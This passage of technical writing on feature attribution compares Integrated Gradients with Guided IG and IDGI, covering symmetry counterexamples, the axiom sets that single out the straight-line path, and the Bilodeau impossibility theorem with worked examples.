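Linear combinations of models are common, so this failure matters more than Yang and colleagues suggest. They play it down on the grounds that people usually explain complex nonlinear networks instead. With IG, the map for the average of five networks' scores is the average of their five maps. A user who wants to know why a classifier preferred "cat" to "dog" can also subtract the "dog" map from the "cat" map to explain the difference between the two scores. With Guided IG or IDGI, the user has to run the method again on the combined score, and the new map may not resemble the old ones.

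### What singles out the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn disprove this with another monotone path, on which feature i has the value

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{\,(x_i - x'_i)^2} .$$

Two features with the same starting and final values move together on this path, so symmetry holds. Features that change by different amounts complete different fractions of their change partway along the path. For F = x₁x₂, with a black baseline and an input of (1, 0.5), the bent path attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while IG attributes 0.25 to each. Symmetry preservation doesn't rule out either result, because it applies only to features with equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas with earlier counterexamples.

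A stronger symmetry axiom, which also swaps the two features' values in the input and the baseline, turns out to be insufficient as well. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do single out IG with other sets of axioms:

- Among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance.
- Among attribution methods in general, only IG satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the score depends only on the sum of the features, then with a baseline of zero each feature gets credit in proportion to its value.
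- For smooth models, only IG satisfies linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these compares two features, possibly in two different models. If one has a gradient at least as large as the other's everywhere between baseline and input, it must get at least as much credit per unit of change.

IG can also be characterised by how it treats products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, IG divides the credit between x₁ and x₂ 100 to 1, in proportion to their powers. Guided IG doesn't follow this rule. For x₁²x₂ with the same baseline and an input of (1, 1), IG gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, but Guided IG moves x₂ early and, with very small steps, gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

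The proof for single paths uses both symmetry and affine scale invariance. From an all-black to an all-white image, all pixels start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry can force them to change together, along a straight line. Affine scale invariance then requires every other path to be a stretched copy of that line. The bent path fails this condition. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, both features go from 0 to 1, and the attributions change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

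These theorems don't prove that the straight line is the best path for photographs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best everywhere, and they say proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. Anyone who prefers another path can reject one of the axioms, as Xu and colleagues do with symmetry preservation.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

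*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, shows that satisfying good axioms doesn't make a method useful for every purpose. If a class of models is rich enough, as neural networks are, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near an input. This result applies to IG and Blur IG, which are both complete and linear. It doesn't cover Guided IG and IDGI, which are complete but not linear, or XRAI's ranking, which is neither.

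A method can fall outside the theorem and still make unreliable predictions. Suppose two models have one feature, with F = x and G = 4x − 3x², and the feature goes from 0 to 1. Both scores rise from 0 to 1, so IG, Guided IG and IDGI, which all satisfy completeness, give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But at x = 1, a small increase in the feature raises F and lowers G, so the direction of the change can't be determined from the attribution. Evaluating each model at x = 1.01 would show it directly.
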